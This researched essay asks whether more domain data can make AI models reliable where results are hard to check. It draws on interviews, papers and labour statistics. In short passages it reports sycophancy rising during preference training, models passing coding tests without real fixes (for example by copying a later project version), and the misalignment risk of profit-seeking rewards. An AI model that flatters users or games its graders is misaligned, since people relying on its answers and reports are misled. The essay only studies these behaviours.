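# Can more domain data make AI reliable where results are hard to check?

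## Data, feedback and what it means to check a result

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, after a developer has fitted its many numerical settings to a huge body of examples. Such models now answer questions, write software and, with access to other programs, carry out long office tasks. They have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a result automatically. Reliability has been harder to reach in fields such as law or medicine, where checking is slow, expensive or a matter of opinion. One prominent claim is that the remaining gaps are mostly a shortage of domain data, meaning expert examples, graded tasks and records of real work from the field. Evaluating that claim requires knowing what a piece of data does during training, and what goes wrong when the judgement that comes with it is missing, mistaken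 or late.

### How a language model learns

Training starts with plain text. The developer cuts documents into tokens (words or fragments of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. One unit of data is a token with the text before it, and the signal is which token actually followed. If the model gave that token probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, and the training procedure adjusts the model's settings to reduce the penalty. Nobody has to label the text, so developers can use enormous amounts of it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their first training stage, called pretraining, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

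After pretraining alone, a language model continues text and does little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Nathan Lambert (2025) prompts an untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with governors, senators and calendar trivia.

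Supervised fine-tuning turns the pretrained model into one that answers prompts. A unit of data is a prompt with a good answer, which used to come from a human writer and now more often comes from a stronger model. It can also be a trajectory, a step-by-step record of a person or system completing a task. Training applies the same token-by-token penalty as pretraining, so each example provides a dense signal. But the example shows only one way to do the job, not which of its features mattered or what a bad attempt would look like. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used roughly 10,000 such examples and the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 (2024) used about a million.

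People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, and the next method exploits this. A unit of data is one prompt, two answers and a verdict on which is better. From many such verdicts the developer trains a reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. The usual formula for the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

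Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. The preferred answer may still be wrong, since the judge may have been choosing between two wrong ones. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The reward model is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves.

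Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces learned preferences with an automatic check wherever one exists. Each item of data is a task, which consists of a prompt and a verifier, or grader, that scores an attempt. For a mathematics problem, the grader compares the final answer with a key, and for a program, it runs tests. The score is typically 1 or 0, but sometimes it is the share of tests passed. The model makes several attempts at the same task, the grader scores them, and training reinforces what the better attempts did. No one has to supply a worked solution, because the model has to find one itself.

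Chris Barber and Denain describe a drawback of that last requirement in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, for which they interviewed 18 people who build or use such tasks. If all attempts at a task succeed, or all fail, the model learns nothing because there is no difference to compare. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3% before they would use a task. Even at 2%, a batch of 64 independent attempts contains no success about 27% of the time. Fine-tuning needs only one good trajectory, so it is more practical where a demonstration is easy to get but a trustworthy grader is not.

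Developers combine these methods in sequence. The Olmo team trained its reasoning model with fine-tuning, then preference pairs, then verifiable rewards, and found gains at each stage. The recipes keep changing. Lambert reports that by 2026 several laboratories were training separate specialist models for different fields and then merging them into one, and that DeepSeek V4 was merged from more than ten.

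### What counts as a check

A task is verifiable, in the sense that matters here, if there is a cheap, fast and accurate check of its result. Cheap and fast matter because reinforcement learning consumes attempts in bulk, and a person who must read each one soon becomes the limit on how much training can happen. (The observation that models improve most readily on whatever is easiest to check goes by the name of verifier's law.)

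A result can have a right answer and still be hard to check. Helen Toner gives two contrasting examples in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. Whether a particular chemical pathway will yield a particular substance has a definite answer, but finding out means running the reaction in a laboratory. A poem that must obey a set of formal constraints has no single correct version, but it suits this kind of training much better than the chemistry does because the constraints are easy to check.

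Developers can make more tasks gradable by having a language model grade them, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). This is flexible because a model can produce a score for nearly anything. Toner cautions that the score may not match what developers care about, and that whether it does is an empirical question for each type of problem.

Even in programming, tests are an imperfect check. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests even though some are better designed than others. Models also find ways to pass without doing the work. In a badly prepared coding task, a model may find the fix in a later version of the same project.

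### Five ways feedback can fall short

Feedback may be absent because nobody has run a chemical reaction, or because choosing one option meant nobody saw how the alternative would have turned out. There may still be plenty of text about the subject for a model to imitate, but there is no score for any particular attempt.

Noisy feedback is right on average, and its errors don't lean in any consistent direction. Preference data contains a lot of it. For example, Lambert shows two answers that ChatGPT once asked him to choose between, which were so similar in content that his choice could not have carried much information.

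Feedback can be biased in a consistent direction. Judges may favour longer answers, or answers that agree with them, and a model trained on their verdicts learns the same bias. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces sycophantic agreement, the habit of siding with a user's stated view at the expense of truth, through the training stages of the smaller Olmo 3 model. Its rate more than doubled at the preference stage, although no human labeller had ranked the main body of pairs, and stayed up through the verifiable-reward stage that followed. In one half of those pairs, the preferred answer was always the one from the larger of two models, and in the other half GPT-4.1 judged the answers. Training on the GPT-judged half alone produced less sycophancy than training on the other half alone, so the method of choosing preferred answers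 made a difference.

Sparse feedback is accurate but carries little information per attempt, either because successes (or failures) are rare or because one score covers a long piece of work. In pretraining, every token provides a signal, whereas in reinforcement learning, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out, a model may generate tens of thousands of tokens to earn a single reward. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, and at a 2% success rate the average is about 0.14 bits. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that reinforcement learning provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining. These figures measure the amount of information, not its value, and much of the recent progress in mathematics and code came from this kind of feedback.

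Feedback may be delayed by weeks, months or years. The delay slows each round of learning and gives other causes time to affect the result, so late scores are often noisy.

### Four tasks

Real tasks tend to suffer from several of these at once. Four of them cover most of the range.

The first is fixing a bug in a program that has tests. The developer gives the model a project in which some tests fail, the model edits the code, and the grader reruns the tests. This feedback is quick, repeatable and mostly accurate. It has a systematic error, usually a tolerable one, because code can pass the tests and still be poorly engineered.

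Contract review has no such test. A lawyer reads the draft, flags the clauses that expose the client and suggests changes, and at that point only another lawyer can judge the work. The second lawyer's feedback comes soon enough and costs their hourly rate. It is noisy, because competent lawyers disagree, and it may be systematically wrong, because lawyers can share a habit of objecting to clauses that never cause trouble. A dispute would test the review more rigorously, but most contracts never lead to one. Replacing the second lawyer with a model makes the judgement cheap but raises Toner's worry, and she gives the quality of a legal analysis as one of her examples.

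Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction of the body to infection, has a clearer outcome, but treatment can hide it. A warning system monitors hospital records to raise an alarm before a patient deteriorates. Whether the patient does deteriorate becomes known hours or days later, and most patients don't, so the feedback is delayed and sparse. If a doctor acts on a correct alarm and antibiotics stop the infection in time, the record looks like that of a patient who was never in danger, and a naive grader would count the alarm as false. Judging the alarm properly would require knowing what would have happened to this patient without treatment, which no record contains.

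A company's five-year strategy is the hardest case. The board chooses once, and five years later there is one result, which also reflects interest rates, competitors and luck. No one sees how the rejected plan would have done. Researchers could collect the histories of thousands of other companies, but each company chose its strategy under different conditions.

### Reliability and average capability

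A model can be good at a task on average and still be unfit to do it alone. If a job has 20 steps that must all go right, and a system gets each step right 95% of the time, it will finish the whole job correctly about 36% of the time (0.95^20), assuming the errors are independent. To finish 95% of jobs correctly, it would need to cut its error rate per step from 5% to about 0.25%.

Whether errors are independent matters a great deal. A system could also average 95% by doing everything right in 95 jobs out of 100 and everything wrong in the other five. It would then finish 95% of jobs, and a user who could recognise the bad five in advance would have little to complain about. So even an accurate average score doesn't establish how reliable a system is. Reliability means how rarely a system fails on the cases it meets in use, and that depends on how the failures are distributed across jobs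 as well as how many there are.

Checks are also useful after training. If the system that gets 95% of steps right has a perfect check after each step and one independent second try whenever it fails, its error rate per step falls from 5% to 0.25%. It then completes about 95% of the 20-step jobs, without further training. Programming gets some of this benefit from its tests. The contract reviewer can get it only from another opinion, and the board choosing a strategy can't check its choice in time for the result to help.

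### What kind of data is missing

"More data" can mean different things. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, divides data shortages into quantity, quality and coverage, and credits the division to Herbie Bradley. When quantity is short, the developer needs more of the same kind of data, such as further programming tasks of the same difficulty. When quality is short, the developer needs better data on the same skills, such as expert step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems, or the existing data with its worst items removed. When coverage is short, the existing data leaves out some knowledge or skills. Forethought's example is a collection of finished financial spreadsheets with no record of how anyone built them.

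In contract review, quantity would mean another thousand reviewed agreements of a familiar type. Quality would mean reviews by leading specialists instead of juniors, and coverage might mean recordings of how a reviewer works through a draft, rather than only the marked-up result. All of these could help a model. But these categories describe what the data demonstrates and to what standard, not whether anyone can tell a good outcome from a bad one. A developer could fill all three gaps and still not know which flagged clauses would ever have hurt the client.

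Feedback on a task can be absent, noisy, systematically wrong, sparse or delayed. The question is which of these problems can be fixed by adding expert examples, graded tasks and records of work from the task's field, without changing the training methods, and whether they can be fixed well enough to make the system reliable.

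## The case that enough domain data will do

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave Patel the optimistic answer in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, a May 2025 podcast episode. Douglas said that even if progress on algorithms stalled, the existing ones would be enough to automate white-collar work, "provided you have enough of the right kinds of data". Bricken expected this to happen within five years, and thought it would happen even if developers had to "hand spoon every single task to the model".

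The claim is more modest than it may seem, because it could be true even if models learn less efficiently than people do and skills learned in one field don't carry over to another. If getting better at mathematics doesn't make a model better at contract review, the developer buys contract-review data. Both men expected research to continue, so this was their fallback case.

The claim depends heavily on the words "right kinds". Earlier in the conversation Douglas said that reinforcement learning had finally delivered "expert human reliability and performance, given the right feedback loop", and that the only conclusive demonstrations so far were in competitive programming and mathematics. He counts many things as data, from recordings of people at work to tasks with a score attached. So he is claiming that somebody can build a suitable feedback loop for most office work at a price worth paying,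 not that enough legal documents will make a reliable lawyer.

### Why office work fell behind code

Anyone who holds this view has to explain why AI improved first at mathematics and code. Douglas accepts the usual explanation, that a computer can check the answers, but he adds two more. The first is that coding is very valuable, so short-staffed laboratories assigned their people to it. The second is that researchers like to work on whatever they regard as clever, and a model earns their respect by beating them in a mathematics contest but not by building a better spreadsheet. If he is right, some fields look impossible to train for only because laboratories have neglected them.

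Patel asked whether a model would soon do his taxes, including going through his inbox and deciding whether champagne was a business expense. Douglas repeatedly said that it depended on whether anyone at a lab cared, and guessed that one person could solve much of it in a month. But he did not expect a model to do the whole job "with a high degree of trust" by May 2026.

He explains the slow progress of robotics the same way. Programmers have left an enormous public record of their work on the code-sharing site GitHub, but nobody has a comparable record of how people move. He thinks robotics would progress the way software has if there were motion recordings from a reasonable fraction of the population.

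Douglas's best example of work without an automatic check was medical. OpenAI had asked doctors to write criteria for marking answers to medical questions, and found that models could apply them well enough to do the marking. His rule of thumb is that if a person off the street could apply the criteria, a model probably can too. He was less sure about marking that needs expertise or taste. A friend at another company had tried to teach models to write well, but struggled to find human writers whose taste he trusted.

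The neglect explanation can be tested, which is a point in its favour. If neglect was the main problem, AI's progress on office work should start to look like its progress on code once laboratories spend serious money on office work.

### Long tasks with easy endings

Long tasks give sparse feedback, which should make them harder to learn, but Douglas pointed out that the end of a long task can be easier to judge than the middle. Judging one paragraph of a business plan is hard. Checking whether a website works, stays online and pleases its visitors is much easier, and checking whether a business made money is easier still. To build a profitable business, a model would have to get a hierarchy of smaller things right, so rewarding the easily checked result could also train the hard-to-judge work that leads up to it.

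Douglas acknowledged that a model must sometimes reach the reward before it can learn from it. Domain data can help with that. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, with independent errors. It finishes about 1% of its attempts, which is below the 2 to 3% that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted before they would train on a task. If recordings of people doing the job raise the success rate per step to 90%, the model finishes about 12% of its attempts, which gives reinforcement learning enough successes to use. Douglas imagined an extreme version, pretraining on "every screen in America", and said that developers could then design very different training tasks from those that today's internet allows.

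This argument may be the most interesting on the optimists' side, because it offers a way to score hard-to-check work without relying on an expert's opinion. But it applies to less of that work than the example of making money online suggests. The owner of an online shop can see within days whether anyone buys. A five-year strategy yields a single profit figure, far too late to train on, and most contract reviews are never tested in a dispute.

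Douglas conceded that timing is a problem in biology, where improvement can go no faster than cells grow. In many other areas, he expected developers to run enough attempts in parallel, although doing this with businesses would require either a realistic simulation or customers who put up with thousands of trial companies. He also described earning money as a goal with "incredible scope for misalignment". There are many ways to make money that nobody would want to reinforce.

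### One model, billions of uses

Collecting domain data looks very wasteful if every task needs its own. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026) describes data companies advertising for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic reviews of company mergers. By Patel's account, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers and rubrics and explain their reasoning. The model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

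Inefficient training can still make sense for a model, because every copy has the skill once training is over. Patel says that what models learn "can be amortized across billions of sessions", meaning that developers can spread the cost of learning over all later uses. He takes their fast-growing revenue as a sign that teaching models common tasks this way is very valuable, even if inefficient.

Patel had put a version of this to Douglas a year earlier. Douglas had said that a university can afford to give detailed, step-by-step teaching to only a few chosen students. Patel replied that a model should justify more of it than a person does, since all the copies benefit. Douglas partly agreed. He said developers have to choose how much to spend on paying people to provide finer-grained rewards and how much to spend on computing, so that the model can find success by trial and error. In 2025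 they were spending far more on computing.

Patel thinks the argument works for common tasks but doesn't cover every job. He thinks AI research can't tell us how much white-collar work consists of common tasks, because that is a question about jobs. Some jobs are predictable, while others bring problems every day that are far from anything in the training data. He counts software engineering among the latter, even though many people expect AI to take it over first. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI makes them more useful.

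His doubt matters because the amortisation argument depends on how many users need the same task. Spending a few thousand dollars to prepare for a task is trivial if a million users will need it, but poor value if only one will. A lawyer's unusual contracts may also be the ones where a mistake costs the most.

### How much of past progress came from data

Patel also believes that better data has driven most of the recent progress. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Competitors can copy data by training on a commercial model's answers, but those answers don't reveal the tricks used to train it. Patel reasons that if the tricks accounted for most of the progress, catching up should take longer. This is suggestive, but competitors can also learn the tricks from published papers and from employees who change jobs.

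In September 2026 Patel and Jerry Han tried to measure the split directly, for pretraining only. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a language model (from GPT-2 to OLMo 2) and a public collection of text (from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb). They trained small models from scratch on combinations of recipe and text, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They measured each improvement by how much less computing was needed to reach the same score, so a new recipe that needs a quarter of the computing is a 4x improvement.

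At their largest budget, a nominal 10^19 arithmetic operations per training run, better text since 2019 was worth 12.0x and better recipes were worth 3.7x. Adding a data effect to a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores across the grid, so the newer text helped old recipes about as much as new ones.

On this evidence, data contributed about three times as much as recipes. Patel and Han warn that the ratio may not hold for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text. They also think many recipe changes were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, a benefit their small runs could not capture.

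Even at full scale, the result would have little bearing on work that is hard to check, because every benchmark question came with an answer key. The text was also mostly web pages, and the experiment did not include expert demonstrations or newly collected records of work. Some of the newer collections are better because their makers trained a filter to predict which pages would raise a model's measured performance, so improving the data also required a way to measure performance.

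The Pile, which includes medical papers, patents and legal opinions, did worse as training data than the web pages from 2019. Patel and Han suspect that much of this material hardly helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary web English. The Pile might have done better than the web pages on a test of legal or medical skill.

### The market for expert tasks

AI companies already consider more domain data worth buying, and much of what they buy is environments. An environment simulates part of a workplace. It includes the programs and files that a model can use, and the rules for what happens when it uses them. Barber and Denain's examples include a copy of Airbnb, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a copy of Excel, where it has to build a table of revenue by region. A grader compares the model's result with a correct one. A single copied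 application can support hundreds of tasks.

Office workflows of this sort were among the main areas of growth when the two published their interviews in January 2026. One founder explained that labs look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable. That is sensible, but it means they have started with office tasks that can be checked, such as expense reports with a correct total, rather than tasks like legal opinions that have no such answer.

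Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though in rare cases an especially complex software task can reach $20,000. A basic copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like the office messaging program Slack. Laboratories pay four to five times the normal price for an exclusive task or environment.

Quality control limits the supply more than money or expertise does. One founder said that finding experts isn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Buyers need to know that contractors didn't use a language model to do the job, and that someone has properly verified each task. A laboratory researcher complained about how many useless environments are on sale, many of them buggy copies of websites hastily made with AI.

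Spending on domain data grew quickly during 2026. The best-documented seller is Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires doctors, lawyers and other professionals to produce training data and assess models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) relays figures that the news site The Information took from a financial document. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from developers of general-purpose models. Roughly two thirds of revenue went to these professionals, who work as contractors. June's revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year.

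In July Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds training environments for AI agents, according to Riley's (2026) *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*. Chinese developers buy from American firms too. The six largest spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling companies, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, although that figure covers much more than environments. This spending is still small compared with spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projected bill of around $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

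Companies that sell domain data endorse the view that enough of it will make AI reliable, and their sales depend on that view. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, wrote that AI "is only as useful as the human expertise behind it" when he announced a $750 million investment that valued the company at $20 billion, as PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports. Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments, concedes that present models are unreliable and promises to produce the data and tests needed to automate work comprehensively. It measures its market against the roughly $18 trillion that American workers earn each year. AI companies' spending on these products is better evidence than the sellers' forecasts, but it mainly shows that the buyers expect the data to help.

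The behaviour of disappointed buyers is more informative. 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on China's data companies, gives top prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour, and a price of around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a record of a complete piece of work. By November 2026 buyers there had begun to calculate their returns and had blacklisted suppliers whose data was a mess. One of their methods is ablation, in which a developer trains a model with and without a batch of data and compares the two versions. It is a good test of whether data is worth its price, provided the developer has a score it trusts for the comparison.

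### What it would cost to teach a profession

A laboratory also pays to use a task after buying it, because the model has to attempt it many times. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, published by Mechanize, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate this cost at $480 per training run, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. Developers typically reuse a task in several training runs, and five uses would cost $2,400. They conclude that it makes little sense to economise on tasks, since a bad $100 task would waste computing worth 24 times its price.

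Mechanize has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and some of the assumptions are generous. Attempts at the time averaged around 100,000 tokens, so the 500,000 was a forecast for the following year. The $15 was the price customers paid to use xAI's Grok 4. The three defend using it because it represents the income a developer gives up by training with its computers instead of renting them out. In an exchange on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, one participant, whom the commenter jsd quotes, guessed that training on one hard software task costs $10 to $1,000. Using $2,400 therefore makes the following example less favorable to the optimists.

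Suppose a developer sets out to teach a model legal work. It orders 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each and spends $2,400 of computing on every one:

10,000 × ($1,000 + $2,400) = $34 million.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives employment and average pay for each occupation in the United States in May 2025. Multiplying the two gives an occupation's yearly wage bill.

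| Occupation | Employees | Mean yearly pay | Yearly wage bill | $34 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 754,500 | $185,840 | $140.2 billion | 0.02% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,449,500 | $94,750 | $137.3 billion | 0.02% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 392,880 | $69,700 | $27.4 billion | 0.12% |

American lawyers together earn $34 million in about half an hour of working time. The profession actually earns more than this, because the survey behind the estimate leaves out the self-employed and partners in unincorporated firms.

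Much worse assumptions hardly change this result. If the developer needed 100,000 tasks and each cost $20,000, a price few tasks reach, the total cost including computing would be $2.24 billion, or 1.6% of one year's pay for lawyers. A model that could do a tenth of lawyers' work would produce $14 billion of work a year at current wages, enough to cover the cost of training in about two months. So Douglas and Bricken are right about the economics of training. If the data works, it is worth buying even at very high prices.

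Running the model seems cheap as well. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, puts it at roughly 3% of what a human would cost. But that estimate is for tasks long enough that the model succeeds only half the time. A programmer with good tests can discard the failures with little effort, while a law firm has to pay a lawyer to find them. If checking a review takes half as long as writing one, the firm spends half the original time checking all the reviews and the other half redoing the ones that failed, so it saves no time. It would do much better with a model that was right 95% of the time, but only if training could make the model that reliable.

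Whether training could do that depends on the graders. The $34 million buys a model that scores well on 10,000 graders, and the sums above assume that a high score means good legal work. If a grader rewards a contract review for flagging every clause on an expert's list, the model learns to flag those clauses. Clients benefit if those clauses would have cost them money. But if some are harmless and the list omits a dangerous one, training on another 10,000 tasks from the same experts will reinforce these mistakes.

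Douglas would presumably reply that the judgement can be broken into simple items, as OpenAI's doctors did, such as whether the review mentions the cap on liability and whether it mentions that the supplier can leave at a month's notice. A model can apply criteria like these consistently, which removes some of the noise. Someone still has to decide which items belong on the list and how much each should count.

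Good graders are hard to build even where results can be tested. 虎嗅 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, and that an audit of 138 of its problems found material faults in 59.4%. A developer can also improve graders by paying for more rounds of checking, but the checkers need a way to recognise good work that doesn't depend on the grader. They can check an expense report against the receipts, but for a contract review they can only collect more opinions.

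## The case that the missing check is the real limit

On a rival view, AI is unreliable at work like contract review because there is nothing better than opinions to train it on, and more examples won't change that. The best-known support for this view is AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), which starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. For example, solving a Sudoku means trying many candidates, but checking a finished grid is trivial.

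According to Wei's verifier's law, the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Wei reasons that a fast, accurate check lets a developer run many training steps and get a lot of signal from each.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in *Verifiability* in November 2025. In his view, a model can practise a task only if it can start again from the same point (the task is resettable), make many attempts (efficient), and have each one scored automatically (rewardable). Where these conditions fail, he thinks developers have to hope that skills carry over from other tasks, or use "weaker means like imitation".

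Contract review and the five-year strategy are both hard to check, but they do badly on Wei's five properties in different ways.

| Wei's property | Contract review | Five-year strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Partly. Lawyers can agree on glaring dangers and differ on the rest | Poor. Directors may not even agree on the goal |
| Fast: a check takes seconds | Only if a model does the marking | No. The result takes five years |
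| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Only if a model does the marking | No. The company follows one plan |
| Low noise: the score closely tracks quality | Doubtful. A second opinion may be wrong too | Poor. Luck and competitors affect the result |
| Continuous reward: solutions are easy to rank | Partly. A marker can count the problems found, but must decide how much each matters | Poor. Profit ranks companies, not the plans one company rejected |

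A model that marks contract reviews would supply speed and scale, but it wouldn't make lawyers agree. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) contains a proof that where judges disagree, no checker that always gives the same answer the same verdict can be perfectly accurate. The idea is simple. If 70 lawyers in 100 would flag a clause and 30 wouldn't, any fixed verdict contradicts at least 30 of them. (If the 30 are simply mistaken, there is still a truth to find, but counting votes won't reveal it.)

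Strategy also fails Karpathy's resetting test, since the board chooses only once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical model of how much human effort AI-assisted work needs, puts product strategy in its hardest category, work that is both novel and hard to check. Even a perfect check would leave people part of that work, because knowing that a plan is wrong doesn't tell them which plan is right.

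These differences could affect how soon AI automates each kind of task. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues against treating all such tasks as one kind. A commenter there expects AI to automate them much sooner when they are merely expensive to check. Contract review is at least partly in that group.

### Why imitation might stop at the experts' level

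The argument against relying on examples is that fine-tuning on expert work trains a model to do what the experts did, including their mistakes. If lawyers miss 10% of dangerous clauses, a model that reproduces their reviews perfectly will also miss 10%, and training on ten times as many reviews only brings a model closer to that rate.

Suppose a developer has a check that recognises dangerous clauses, and a model that misses 10% of them reviews the same contract twice. If its errors are independent, both attempts miss a given clause only 1% of the time. When only one attempt catches the clause, training can reinforce that attempt. Repeating this over many contracts could bring the model's error rate below 10%, although no lawyer showed it how. Without the check, the developer can't tell which attempt to reinforce.

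Wei describes the same sequence in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*. A model first imitates until some of its attempts succeed, but to "beat the teacher" it has to learn from the rewards for its own attempts.

The skill of the lawyers who wrote the training examples sets only a rough ceiling on the model. If lawyers make different mistakes, a model trained on the work of many may learn their common judgement and do better than a typical lawyer, though the errors they share will remain. Without a check, nobody knows how high the ceiling is. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) calls the quality of the example solutions in that case "an assumption about the source of the data".

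*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) restates a theoretical result by Setlur and colleagues for problems that experts solve in varied ways. With *n* examples, the shortfall in reward from imitating the experts shrinks no faster than 1/√*n*, while the shortfall from training a verifier and following its scores shrinks roughly as 1/*n*. Cutting the shortfall to a tenth therefore takes at least 100 times as many examples by imitation, but only about ten times as many with a verifier. However, the verifier learns from examples that already come with rewards, which contract review lacks.

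Experiments give mixed support. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model trained to find counterexamples to false mathematical claims. After the model was fine-tuned to imitate examples that all had a counterexample, its success at recognising true theorems fell from 27% to zero. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check then raised it to 65%. However, adding true theorems to the fine-tuning examples might have prevented much of the drop.

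In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), reinforcement learning with scores from a 20-billion-parameter model reached 84.20 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Fine-tuning on answers written by a stronger, 120-billion-parameter model reached 81.93. The smaller model's scores were therefore more useful for training than the stronger model's answers, but the comparison doesn't show that the trained model became better than the stronger one.

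The best counter-evidence is Sagtani and Garg's *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). They built tasks that ask a model to diagnose faults in AI training jobs, and a program grades the answers. Fine-tuning a small model on 1,200 correct answers raised its average score on the hard tasks from 0.309 to 0.828. Adding 60 steps of reinforcement learning raised it to 0.830, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. On tasks with unfamiliar wording and variants, the gain from reinforcement learning was measurable but only about 0.003.

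The model's remaining mistakes seem to have been too consistent for training to fix. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks it hadn't mastered, it earned the same score on all three attempts, so the grader had few better attempts to reward. A larger model or a longer run might have produced better attempts.

But the study doesn't test the ceiling, because the example answers came from the program that generated the tasks and so contained no expert errors to overcome. Correct examples accounted for nearly all of the result. They were correct because the program could compute the right answer, and no such program exists for reviewing a real contract.

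### Three claims in one law

People use verifier's law to support three claims: that AI improves faster on checkable tasks, that it will solve every checkable task that can be solved, and that it won't become reliable at tasks without a check. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Progress in mathematics and code fits the claim about speed. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a talk from a company that sells training data and evaluations, contrasts rapid gains there with limited progress in research planning and strategic decisions. Wei supports his law by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also observes that virtually every popular benchmark of the past ten years has the first four of his properties, and that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. This selection makes the law look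 better supported than it is, because no famous benchmark would have recorded equally fast progress on a task like writing a tactful letter.

A defender can reply that users notice the unevenness without any benchmark. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), a conversation he posted, Karpathy notes that models can restructure a 100,000-line program but also advise someone who wants to wash their car to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. Yet that question has an obvious right answer, so difficulty of checking can't explain the failure. Karpathy explains the unevenness by both whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care" about it, so he concedes a good deal to Douglas's view that laboratories have neglected some tasks. He also attributes much of GPT-4's improvement at chess to the large amount of chess data OpenAI added to its pretraining.

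Whether a task looks checkable can also depend on how good the attempts are. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, another LessWrong post, gives the example of reproducing an experiment. Almost every model before GPT-5 failed to produce a fully correct reproduction, but the number of requirements met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5. In 2023 the attempts were so bad that a grader would have found little difference between them, and the task would have seemed unsuitable for this kind of training.

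The claim that AI will solve every solvable task that can be checked is harder to assess, because any task AI fails at can be called unsolvable. Anyone can check the prime factors of a huge number by multiplying them, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them. Checking a wrong guess doesn't show how close it was, so the task lacks Wei's fifth property. His more careful prediction covers only solvable problems with all five properties, such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size. Even a good check doesn't guarantee quick learning. When Sagtani and Garg skipped the examples and relied on their grader alone, with credit for partly correct answers, 60 steps of training raised the small model's score only from 0.309 to 0.325.

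Neither Wei nor Karpathy goes quite as far as claiming that reliability requires a check. Only that claim would refute the optimists, and machine translation and speech recognition are evidence against it. Translation systems learned mainly from texts that people had translated, such as parliamentary records, and speech recognisers learned largely from recordings with transcripts. Both were trained mainly to predict what the human had written. The systems became useful to enormous numbers of people without a program that could decide whether a new translation was right.

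Speech recognition and translation had partial checks. Developers could count the wrong words in a transcript by comparing it with a human one. Translation was harder to score because a sentence has many good translations, so developers measured overlap with reference translations and asked bilingual readers to judge the output. These checks helped developers choose between systems even when they weren't used for training.

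Still, the system learned mostly from examples, and the strict version of the claim is false. Imitation worked because there were vast numbers of examples, most were right, and matching a competent human was good enough. Many users could also tolerate an odd sentence. A hospital translating consent forms needs greater reliability and would probably still want a bilingual person to read them. So a task without an automatic check can become reliable if its examples are reliable, but there is little reason to expect imitation to do much better than its sources. In contract review, reliability would therefore depend on how often the lawyers are right.

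### When checking is as hard as doing the work

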